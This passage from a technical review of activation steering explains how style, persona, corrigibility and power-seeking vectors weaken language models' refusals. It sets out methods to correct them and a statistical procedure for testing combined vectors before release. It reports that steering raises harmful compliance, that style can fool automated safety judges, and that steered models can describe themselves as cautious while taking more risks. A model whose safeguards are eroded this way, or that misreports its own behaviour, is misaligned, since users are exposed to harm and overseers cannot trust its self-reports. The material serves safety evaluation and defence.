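The simplest correction is projection, which subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. It turned the invented brevity vector (2, −0.5) into (1.4, 0.7). This shortened the vector from 2.06 to 1.57, so some researchers stretch the result back to the original length, which here gives (1.84, 0.92). Stretching also strengthens whatever else is left in the vector, but usually not by much. If the cosine between the original vector and the refusal direction is −0.2, what is left grows by 2%.

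Projection removes the overlap whichever way it points, so if a vector pushes toward refusal, projection removes a push that may have been protecting the model. For example, it could well make the careless, disagreeable and anxious persona that Li, Yang and colleagues tested even more harmful. It makes sense to use projection only on vectors that push against refusal. Even for those, Li and colleagues found that it usually removes only 15 to 25% of a vector's effect on harmful compliance.

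### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci keep the subtraction but replace the refusal direction with a direction d, which they learn separately for each steering vector:

v* = v − (v · d) d, stretched back to the length of v

Their method, constrained ablation, looks for a d that restores refusals while limiting two costs. It relies on three measurements:

- **Safety.** The unsteered model writes the first four tokens of its answer to a harmful request. The method then compares how likely the unsteered and steered models are to use refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", at those positions.
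- **Target effect.** On prompts that bring out the trait, the corrected vector must give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original vector over 16 tokens.
- **False refusals.** On 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the corrected vector must not make refusal words more likely than they are without steering.

The safety measure, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsteered and steered models, summed over refusal words only. If the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 50% and the steered model gives it 25%, that word adds 0.35 to D. If the steered model gives it 80% instead, the word subtracts 0.24. Training favors a lower D, so it rewards a vector for making the model refuse more than it did without steering, as long as the vector stays within the two limits.

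Training starts from a random d and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the loss on a batch of prompts: D + λ₁ × (change in target effect − its limit) + λ₂ × (increase in false refusals − its limit).
2. Adjust d slightly to lower the loss, then rescale d to length one.
3. Raise the weight λ for any limit that the vector exceeds, and lower it, though never below zero, for any limit that the vector respects.

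Because of the third step, the researchers don't have to guess how much weight to give each penalty. They set the limits, and the procedure adjusts these weights until the vector roughly meets them. It doesn't guarantee the best possible d. One run takes about 90 minutes on a single data-center GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The training requests were either plain or reworded in one of three fixed ways. The test added three automated attacks that the training had not included. These are the average harmful compliance rates over all seven kinds of request and three vectors (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness), at a strength of 1:

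| Model | Unsteered | Steered | After simple projection | After constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Simple projection undid 45% of the damage on Qwen2.5-14B, but only about 15% on Llama and the other Qwen model. Constrained ablation undid nearly all of the damage on Llama and left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. It also worked against the three unfamiliar attacks.

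The correction is less complete at high strengths. Li and Kasneci trained at strengths of 0.5 or less and report that, averaged over the three vectors, harmful compliance after correction never exceeded the unsteered rate by more than 4.6 points, even at 1.5. But on Llama, the corrected corrigibility vector at 1.5 still raised harmful compliance by 7.1 points on plain requests and 12.5 points on prompts that target the opening of the answer. The original vector had raised it by 43.7 and 47.2 points, so the correction removed most of the increase, but a developer still shouldn't deploy that vector at that strength.

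Constrained ablation also repaired the conciseness vector, the result most relevant to style. On Qwen2.5-7B, average harmful compliance fell from 32.5% with the original vector to 12.2% with the corrected one, about half the unsteered rate. On plain requests, it fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, and the answers stayed just as short.

#### The cost in target effect and false refusals

Another model rated how strongly the answers showed each trait, on a scale from 0 to 10. The corrected vectors had on average 105% of the original vectors' effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. The biggest loss was on Qwen2.5-14B at positive strengths, where about 75% of the effect remained.

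A stricter limit would probably have avoided much of this loss. The original power-seeking vector raised Qwen2.5-14B's trait score by 1.64 points and its harmful compliance by 9.9 percentage points. With the strictest limit Li and Kasneci tried, the corrected vector still raised the trait score by 1.52 points, and harmful compliance was 2.7 percentage points below the unsteered rate. The loosest limit lowered harmful compliance by only another 1.3 percentage points, but the vector then raised the trait score by just 0.65 points.

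False refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the worst corrected vector raised the false refusal rate by 3.2 points over the unsteered model. The original vectors had lowered Llama's rate on these requests by 2.4 to 5.6 points at a strength of 1, and the correction removed most of that benefit.

Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on false refusals for Llama's corrigibility vector, the false refusal rate rose 13 points above the unsteered rate. When they dropped both limits, it rose 50 points and the vector reduced corrigibility instead of increasing it.

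The safety measure counts only stock refusal words at the start of an answer, which could cause problems for some styles. A warm refusal might open with sympathy instead, and this would count as a lost refusal. Training might then remove some of the warmth to bring back "I'm sorry, but I cannot."

The method also does not try to protect honesty or calibration. At a strength of 1, the correction changed accuracy on a trivia test by at most 1.3 points compared with the original vectors, which suggests that it does little harm to factual recall. Li and Kasneci did not measure whether the corrected vectors changed how often the models agreed with false beliefs or how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

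### Why removing more directions did not help

If refusal involves several directions, removing several from the vector might seem better than removing one. Li and Kasneci tried this on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows changes from the unsteered model:

| Directions removed | Power-seeking: harmful compliance | Power-seeking: trait score | Conciseness: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +8.0 |
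| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | −12.3 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | −11.6 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | −11.4 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | −10.3 |

Removing a second direction from the power-seeking vector lowered harmful compliance by another 1.9 points but reduced the trait effect by more than half. In every other case, removing more directions did not improve safety further.

Li and Kasneci suggest that the extra directions overlap with the intended effect. Alternatively, one direction may be enough for this kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* reports that removing a single direction from a model's activations suppresses its safety refusals, and that removing more directions has little further effect.

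But a simpler explanation is geometric. Because the method stretches the corrected vector back to its original length, removing one well-chosen direction can turn v into any vector of the same length that lies less than 90 degrees away from it. Removing two, four or eight directions can produce exactly the same set of vectors. The extra directions therefore did not expand the options available in training, and the differences in the table must come from how training went or from noise in the tests.

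Constrained ablation can add a push toward refusal as well as remove a push away from it. Removing the direction (0.63, −0.78) from the brevity vector (2, −0.5) leaves (0.96, 0.78), and rescaling that to the original length gives (1.60, 1.30). The original vector pushed away from the refusal direction (−1, 2), but the new one pushes toward it. This may be why both Qwen models ended up safer than they started.

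For each vector they tried, Li and Kasneci found another less than 90 degrees away that has a similar effect on the trait and does much less harm. This result is useful, but it supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the damage comes from a separable component of the vector.

### Optimizing the whole vector

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, search for such a vector directly. They start from the original vector v₀ and adjust all of its entries to minimize

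L(v) = |z(v) − z(v₀)|² on harmless prompts + λ |z(v) − z(0)|² on harmful prompts

Here z is the activation at the last token, at a layer after the one where the vector is added, and z(0) is its value without steering. The corrected vector should therefore act like the original on harmless prompts and have no effect on harmful ones. The researchers hold the vector's length fixed so that training can't just shrink it. The method needs only 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts and takes minutes.

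They tested it with corrigibility and survival-instinct vectors. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original corrigibility vector raised harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%. After correction, the rate ranged from 26.6% to 34.1%, depending on the layer where they compared activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected rate ranged from 16.9% to 19.7%, below the unsteered 25.6%.

Aravindan and colleagues say their method brings harmful compliance below the unsteered rate. On Qwen, this is true only for some layers, and they have no principled way to choose one. The best Qwen result is only 2.1 points below the unsteered rate, or about seven of 320 requests. The test used only plain requests, so it doesn't cover the adversarial prompts on which steering usually does the most damage.

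The method can also be used in reverse, to make a refusal vector cause fewer false refusals. On Qwen, a refusal vector cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered from 56.3% to 38.4%. The corrected vector raised that share to 61.3%, but harmful compliance rose to 27.5%. It kept only about a quarter of the safety gain on Qwen and half on Llama.

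Aravindan and colleagues warn that the method may fail when the style should also apply to refusals. A vector that makes a model answer in German should make it refuse in German too, but matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts pulls refusals back toward English. Personas and warm tones could have the same problem.

### Building the vector from safer examples

Xiong and colleagues dealt with safety while building the vector instead of afterwards. They had built their compliance vector from harmless instructions only. For a safety-aware version, which they call STEER-BIND, they paired 50 harmless instructions with complying replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals, then extracted the main direction as before. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

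| Measure | Unsteered | Compliance vector | Safety-aware vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful compliance, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Harmful compliance, adversarial prompts | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The safety-aware vector avoided nearly all of the damage, but it is hard to tell whether it still reduced false refusals, which was the compliance vector's purpose. The unsteered model refused only about two of the 100 harmless prompts, so there was little room for improvement. Xiong and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

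For a style vector, a developer could add harmful requests to both sides of the contrast and pair them all with refusals. To isolate brevity, for example, the refusals would be short on one side and long on the other. Refusal would then mostly cancel in the subtraction, and brevity would remain. This would take little more work than the ordinary method, but Xiong and colleagues tried their approach only on the compliance vector.

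### Steering only some requests

The remaining option is to leave the vector unchanged and limit when it is applied. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering (2026)* lists two such methods, which researchers have mostly used to add a refusal vector without causing false refusals.

Conditional steering checks the activation first and applies the vector only if the request meets a condition. Null-space steering replaces the fixed vector with a push that depends on the activation:

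h′ = h + αMh

Here M is a matrix that maps some activations almost to zero (they lie in its "null space"), so steering barely changes them. For a refusal vector, researchers choose M so that these include the activations from harmless requests. For a style vector, M would instead need to map the activations from harmful requests almost to zero, so that the model answers harmless requests in the new style and handles harmful ones as it would without steering.

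Mistakes on harmless requests would do less harm than they do with refusal vectors. If the check wrongly flags a recipe question as harmful, the user gets an answer in the model's default style instead of a refusal.

The check's serious mistakes are the harmful requests it misses. Suppose a brevity vector raises compliance with adversarial prompts by 20 points, and the check catches 60% of those prompts. If the vector affects the missed prompts as much as the others, it still raises compliance by 8 points. The real figure could easily be higher, because a rewording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the check.

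Steering only when a condition is met doesn't solve the problem by itself, as Siu and colleagues showed with conditional steering against hallucination. But their vectors were not for style, and a condition built to detect harmful requests might work better.

### Combining corrected vectors

With simple projection, correcting two vectors and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and correcting the sum, as long as the vectors aren't rescaled in between. But in most tests, projection removed less than half of the damage, and the rest remains in the sum.

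Constrained ablation doesn't have this property, because each vector has its own learned direction. Li and Kasneci compared these directions for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and found cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84, depending on the pair and the model.

They also tested whether one shared direction would work for a new vector. They averaged the three directions learned on Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. This cut the increase in harmful compliance by about half, from 10.6 points to 4.7, while removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

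Because the directions differ, adding corrected vectors together can restore some of the harmful push that the correction removed. Suppose the learned harmful directions for two style vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Correcting each one separately, without stretching, gives (0, 1) and (0.64, −0.48). Neither has any push left along its own harmful direction, but their sum, (0.64, 0.52), has a push of 0.64 along the first direction and 0.80 along the second. The sum of the original vectors had a push of 2 along each.

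Small side effects that remain after correction can also add up to a large one when vectors are combined, if the model refuses only above a threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, a corrected vector that still lowered the refusal score by 0.5 would raise compliance with plain requests from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase most tests would miss. Three such vectors together would raise it to 6.7%.

Combining corrected vectors could also make the model refuse harmless requests, if constrained ablation has given each vector a slight push toward refusal. The limit on false refusals doesn't prevent this, because training enforces it only for each vector separately. The correction also doesn't reduce the general disruption that grows with the size of the combined vector, because the corrected vectors keep their original length.

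Separating the style vectors from one another, as Ogasawara and colleagues do, does not remove the need for a safety correction. Even adding the refusal direction as another axis and keeping its coordinate fixed would not help, because moving along the warmth axis still adds the whole warmth vector, including any component opposite to the refusal direction.

Conditional steering uses a check to decide whether to steer the model on each request. If the check runs before any vector is applied and turns them all off for a flagged request, the model treats that request exactly as it would without steering, however many vectors the developer has combined. Requests that the check misses still get all the vectors.

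When vectors enter at the same layer, it is better to correct their sum by treating α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ as a single vector and running constrained ablation on it. The safety measure and the limit on false refusals then apply to the combination that users will encounter, and the limit on target effect protects the combined style. Vectors at different layers have no single sum to correct, so a developer would have to optimize them jointly.

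The main drawback is the number of runs. Four style vectors allow 11 combinations of two or more, which would take about 16.5 hours of GPU time at 90 minutes each. If each vector had two possible strengths, there would be 72 combinations, which would take 108 hours. OPIUM would be much faster, but less evidence supports it.

The sum of a style vector and its correction needs its own safety test, even if each vector has passed one separately. Xiong and colleagues advise retesting a steered model whenever the vector, layer or strength changes, and adding a second vector also changes the steering.

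No published study appears to have corrected a sum of style vectors or measured refusals after combining separately corrected vectors. Aravindan and colleagues list combining several optimized vectors as an open question, and Feng and colleagues leave safety-constrained personality vectors to future work. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) comes closest. It splits a composite vector into recognizable parts, and removing the parts related to rejection made a model comply with more harmful requests. The same method could in principle find and remove parts that weaken refusals, but the paper doesn't test this.

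## How a deployer can test a combination of vectors

No published procedure covers combined style vectors, and official guidance on testing language models focuses on other topics. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, deals mostly with capabilities and excludes tests of refusal and of how a model tends to behave. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark tests in general. A deployer therefore has to assemble a procedure from studies of single vectors, research on fine-tuning and ordinary statistics.

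### What the usual checks miss

A developer who builds a style vector normally checks that the style appears, the text stays fluent and scores on a knowledge test do not drop. A vector can pass all three checks and still weaken refusals.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. They designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests. With vectors built by difference of means, it mostly did so on plain requests but not on adversarial prompts:

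| Model | Change in MMLU score | Safe answers, plain harmful requests | Safe answers, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7 points | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3 points | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1 point | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 points | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

None of these changes in scores on MMLU, the knowledge test, was statistically significant. Goyal and Daumé also tried four other steering methods. In all 20 combinations of model and method, steering reduced safe answers to adversarial prompts by 5 to 30 points. On plain requests, the change ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5.

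A vector meant to reduce false refusals acts close to whatever produces refusals, so these figures may overstate the risk from a vector for tone or length. They are still a strong reason to include adversarial prompts in any test. Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem with vectors meant to make models rely more on a supplied text. The vectors worked, but irrelevant text also misled the steered models more often. Honesty tests should therefore include misleading questions as well as straightforward ones.

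A single safety benchmark can also mislead. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, added a sycophancy vector to three models during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, a method meant to stop models from learning sycophancy. They then ran three public safety benchmarks. As the vector's strength rose from 0 to 3 on Qwen2.5-14B, harmful compliance on HarmBench stayed at 48%, the StrongREJECT harm score fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points.

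Each of these figures comes from one run without error bars, and a vector may have different effects when used during training than during generation. Still, a developer who ran only StrongREJECT would have reported an improvement.

Asking the steered model how it would behave would be easier, but its answer may not predict what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models toward or away from risk. They gave the models personality questionnaires and two games of chance, in which the model chooses how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. Vectors built from descriptions of people clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed the choices in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed its choices in all 16 tests and had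 only weak effects on the questionnaire answers.

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined one vector of each kind. When they reversed the sign of the questionnaire vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A combination of vectors can therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks. The study covers only risk-taking, but it is a good reason to grade a steered model's answers to real requests instead of asking the model whether it would refuse them.

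### The steps

Several of the steps below come from research on fine-tuning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) borrows methods from laboratory measurement to detect changes in a model's behavior after further training. The steps marked "inference" follow from the evidence on combined vectors or from general statistics, but no published study has applied them to combined style vectors.

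| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix and record the exact configuration | Xiong and colleagues; NAAIMES |
| 2. Confirm that the intended styles appear | Inference |
| 3. Test the unsteered model twice | Kaplan |
| 4. Measure refusals, false refusals, honesty and calibration | Goyal and Daumé and Tang and colleagues for refusals; inference for the full set of measures |
| 5. Do this with no vector, each vector alone, each pair and the full set | Inference |
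| 6. Repeat with random vectors of equal length | Kocielnik and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues |
| 7. Repeat with the same styles requested in a prompt | Li, Yang and colleagues |
| 8. Compute the interactions | Inference |
| 9. Compare the results with limits set beforehand | Kaplan for the method; inference for the limits |
| 10. Retest after any change of vector, layer, strength or model | Xiong and colleagues for the first three; inference for the model |

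#### Fixing the configuration

Xiong and colleagues treated a model and its fixed vector as one system, and a deployer should do the same. The test record should include the model version, the vectors, their layers and strengths, the token positions, the system prompt, the sampling temperature and the maximum answer length. It is best to choose layers and strengths on harmless prompts first, as Li and colleagues did for layers, so that the safety test doesn't influence the choice.

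The record should also include the reasoning setting. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change.

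Steered models may not follow this pattern, but a deployer who might shorten or turn off reasoning to save money should test the model both ways.

#### Checking the test itself

A safe result is weak evidence of safety if the vectors had no effect, as may have happened with the steered Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B personas. The deployer should therefore have another model or a group of people rate how strongly each style appears. Reading some answers also helps, because a good score can hide a poor result. For example, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes steering against social bias that, in fine-tuned models, mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

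Testing the unsteered model twice shows how much results vary by chance. If harmful compliance is 2% in one run and 4% in the next, a 2-point rise under a style vector is not evidence of harm.

Kaplan also fine-tuned models on known amounts of harmful advice to check that the test could detect real changes. A deployer could run a similar check in an isolated test environment by applying, at a few low strengths, a vector already known to weaken refusals.

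#### What to measure

A reasonable set of tests for one condition might look like this:

| Behavior | What to count | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of plain requests | Harmful answers | 400 |
| Refusal of adversarial prompts | Harmful answers | 400 |
| False refusals | Refusals of harmless requests, half of which sound dangerous | 400 |
| Honesty | Wrong answers to 200 questions, with and without a false belief stated by the user | 400 |
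| Missing warnings | Answers that leave out a necessary warning | 100 |
| Calibration | Expected calibration error, and average confidence minus accuracy | 400 |

Public benchmarks cover most of this table. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Siu and colleagues' public suite includes tests of sycophancy and hallucination. A deployer would probably have to write their own questions to test for missing warnings, and should let the model answer at its normal length.

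The prompts should come from several published sets, with a separate result for each. Li and Kasneci's conciseness vector made the model less safe on five kinds of adversarial prompt and safer on a sixth, so an average can hide a serious failure. Fixed prompts understate the danger from people who adapt to the system's replies, so a deployer who expects determined attackers should also hire specialists to test the steered system.

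The test should include some of the deployer's own everyday tasks, because style vectors can change many other behaviors. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 of the 66 others, depending on the model. About 64% of the variation in these side effects followed one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. A brevity vector could therefore also make a model explain less and take less initiative.

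#### Random vectors and prompted styles

With three style vectors, step 5 gives eight conditions: no vector, three single vectors, three pairs and the full set. To help explain any damage, the deployer should also test random vectors with the same length as the combined style vector, added at the same layer. If the style vectors are added at different layers, the deployer should replace each one with a random vector of the same length.

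Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random vectors per model. They counted an effect as real only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average, in the intended direction. Ranking the style vectors' result against the eight random ones would be less convincing, because it would come out worst about one time in nine even if the style vectors were no worse than random ones. Using 19 random vectors would reduce this chance to one in 20.

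Prompting for the same styles shows whether the styles or the vectors cause the damage. The prompted and steered answers should show the styles about equally strongly, or the comparison will favor the method with the weaker effect on style.

The test has 17 conditions, made up of eight steered or unsteered conditions, eight random vectors and one prompted version. With 2,100 prompts per condition, the model writes about 36,000 answers. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 per model for their study.

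### Judges that react to style

Deployers will probably use another language model to grade most of these answers. This is risky for tests of style vectors, because an answer's style can affect the grade it receives.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels almost perfectly. But when the answers read like stories, the share of harmful ones that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, while the share of safe ones it wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 14%. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges in the study.

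Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful, with or without a storytelling vector. At these error rates, the classifier would flag

- without the vector: 0.88 × 20% + 0.22 × 80% = 35.2%
- with the vector: 0.64 × 20% + 0.14 × 80% = 24.0%

The vector would appear to make the model much safer without preventing a single harmful answer.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to use the same grader throughout. Kaplan argues that the grader's biases then cancel in a before-and-after comparison, as long as those biases stay the same. Style vectors can change those biases by changing the style of the answers the grader reads.

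The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers. NAAIMES recommends this for automated scoring in general, but a test of style vectors needs a separate sample for each condition. If the judge misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the corrected rate is

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, this gives 20% in both cases. The correction adds uncertainty because m and f are estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a statistical test for showing that a failure rate is below a limit when the judge makes mistakes, and measures how much precision the test loses when the judge's error rates have to be estimated.

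A second automatic judge can't replace human raters. Ong and colleagues' two judges agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but blind human ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering on only four of 15 behaviors. Responses to adversarial prompts may be especially hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language-model judges can't reliably measure how well a model resists such prompts.

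### Measuring the interaction

Let r(0) be the failure rate with no vector, r(A) and r(B) the rates with each vector alone, and r(AB) the rate with both. The interaction is

I = r(AB) − r(A) − r(B) + r(0)

If the separate effects simply add, I is zero. A positive value means that the combination fails more often than the separate tests predict.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests with no vector, 4% with a warmth vector, 5% with a brevity vector and 13% with both. The vectors separately add 2 and 3 points, so if their effects were additive, the rate with both would be 7%. The interaction is the difference between the measured rate and that figure, 13 − 7 = 6 points.

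With n different prompts in each condition, the standard error of the interaction is

SE = √[(the sum of r × (1 − r) over the four conditions) / n]

With 400 prompts per condition, the standard error is about 2.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 10.6 points, so there is probably some interaction, but its size is very uncertain. Detecting smaller interactions takes far more data. At similar failure rates, a deployer would need about 1,900 prompts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 3 points.

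#### Choosing the scale

Adding the effects on the log-odds scale gives a different result for the example. If r is the failure rate, the odds of failure are r / (1 − r), and adding effects on the log-odds scale means multiplying these odds. The warmth vector multiplies the odds by 2.04 and the brevity vector by 2.58. Multiplying the unsteered odds of 2/98 by both gives 0.107, or a failure rate of 9.7%.

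The actual rate of 13% is now only 3.3 points above the prediction. On the log-odds scale, the interaction is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.52, so chance could easily explain it. The same data give a statistically significant interaction on one scale but not on the other. A deployer has to choose the scale before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the more convenient answer.

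Percentage points are more useful for a release decision because they measure how many more answers are harmful. Log-odds are more useful for studying how the vectors interact because they partly correct for the distortion a refusal threshold causes, although how well they do this depends on how far requests are from the threshold. In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends a family of statistical models that can analyze results on the log-odds scale and account for differences in difficulty between prompts.

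An interaction of zero does not make a combination safe, whichever scale a deployer chooses. If two vectors each raise harmful compliance by 10 percentage points and together raise it by 20, their interaction on that scale is zero, but the combination is still too unsafe to release.

### Using the same prompts in every condition

The standard error above applies when each condition uses different prompts. Using the same prompts in every condition takes no extra work and usually gives a more precise comparison, because differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel.

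For each prompt, record 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then apply the interaction formula to its four results. The average over all prompts is the interaction. These 400 shared prompts would produce the failure rates in the example:

| Prompts | When the model fails | Value for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 348 | Never | 0 |
| 8 | In all four conditions | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 8 | With warmth, and with both | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
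| 12 | With brevity, and with both | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| 24 | Only with both | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

The average is 24/400, or 6 points, as before. The standard error is now the standard deviation of these values divided by √400, which is 1.2 points instead of 2.3. Getting the same precision with separate prompts would take nearly four times as many. The gain will usually be smaller in practice, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

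*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of analysis.

For a simple comparison of two conditions, a deployer can use an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts whose result differs between them. Suppose ten prompts fail only with the vector and four fail only without it. If the vector had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of harm.

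#### Rewordings and repeated answers

Many adversarial test sets reword the same request in several ways. Goyal and Daumé applied 25 adversarial prompts to each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 tests. But a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the others, so these tests provide less information than 2,500 independent ones would. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.2, they provide only about as much as 430 independent tests. Miller gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for such groups. On one reading test, the standard errors from this formula were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

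Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly across prompts, Miller calculates that two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers bring little further benefit, and the reduction can't exceed two thirds without more prompts.

The test should use the sampling temperature that users will get. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the model's answers less random, because this can change the average result and even increase the noise.

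### What zero failures can establish

Suppose the full set of vectors produces no harmful answers on 300 prompts. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. When n independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

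Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that the usual error bars are unreliable for small tests more generally. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For zero failures in 300, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.3%.

At a limit of 1%, a chatbot that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month could still answer 100 of them. These limits apply only to requests like those in the test.

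### Three vectors at several strengths

A deployer who fixes the strength of every vector needs to test only eight conditions. If users can instead set tone, length and persona to off, low, medium or high, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 configurations. Testing all of them on 2,100 prompts would require about 134,000 answers.

Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, covers every pair of settings in fewer tests. Here 16 configurations are enough. The rows and columns of this table give the levels for tone and length, and the cells give the level for persona:

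| | Length off | Length low | Length medium | Length high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tone off** | off | low | medium | high |
| **Tone low** | low | medium | high | off |
| **Tone medium** | medium | high | off | low |
| **Tone high** | high | off | low | medium |

In the plan's 16 tests, every level of tone appears exactly once with every level of length, and every level of persona appears exactly once with every level of tone and every level of length. Fewer tests could not cover every pair, because tone and length alone have 16 pairs of levels.

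However, the plan has serious gaps. It never tests all three vectors at their highest level, which may well be the most dangerous setting. It also never tests a vector on its own, so it can't show how much a combination adds to the separate effects. A deployer should use the plan in addition to the eight main conditions, and should always test the highest setting.

Pairwise testing can also miss failures that need three settings at once. In the earlier threshold example, the model refused a harmful request under every pair of vectors and complied only when all three were applied. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) warns that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40% or more of the bugs in ordinary software. In one NASA application, single settings triggered 67% of failures, including pairs raised the total to 93%, and including triples raised it to 98%. Nobody knows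 whether steering vectors follow a similar pattern.

Offering fewer choices would be simpler. A company that replaces three sliders with five presets has only five combinations to approve and can test each one thoroughly.

### Setting limits for release

A deployer should write down the limits before running the test. The right numbers depend on the product, but a reasonable policy would require all of the following:

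- On plain requests, the 95% interval for the increase in harmful compliance stays below 2 points.
- On each kind of adversarial prompt, it stays below 5 points.
- Harmful compliance also stays below a fixed ceiling, since a small increase is no comfort if the unsteered model is already unsafe.
- False refusals, wrong answers, agreement with false beliefs, missing warnings and calibration error each stay within their own limits.
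- The intended styles are still clearly present.

The limits apply to the top of the interval because otherwise a small or noisy test could pass by failing to detect a problem. Kaplan likewise reports how large a change a test could have missed when it detects none.

Suppose that, on 400 plain requests, the full set turns four refusals into harmful answers and four harmful answers into refusals. The estimated change is zero, with an interval from about −1.4 to 1.4 points, so the combination passes. If 40 adversarial prompts changed in each direction, the interval would run from about −4.4 to 4.4 points. That is just within the 5-point limit, but meeting a 2-point limit would require nearly five times as many prompts.

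Each behavior has to pass its own limit. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear changes in two of seven behaviors even though the overall score did not move. Requiring a combination to pass every limit doesn't make an unsafe one more likely to pass, but it does make a safe one more likely to fail by chance. If a combination fails on one behavior, a larger test of that behavior can show whether the failure was due to chance.

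### What to do after a failure

The control conditions help a deployer decide what to fix. These suggestions are inferences, since no published study has tried them on combined style vectors:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| One vector fails alone | That vector | Rebuild it from safer examples or correct it |
| Each vector passes alone but a combination fails | A threshold or an interaction | Lower the strengths, drop a vector or correct the sum |
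| Random vectors of equal length also fail | The total size of the push | Lower the strengths or steer at fewer layers |
| The prompted styles also fail | The styles themselves | Choose different styles |
| The prompted styles pass | The vectors | Use the prompt instead |

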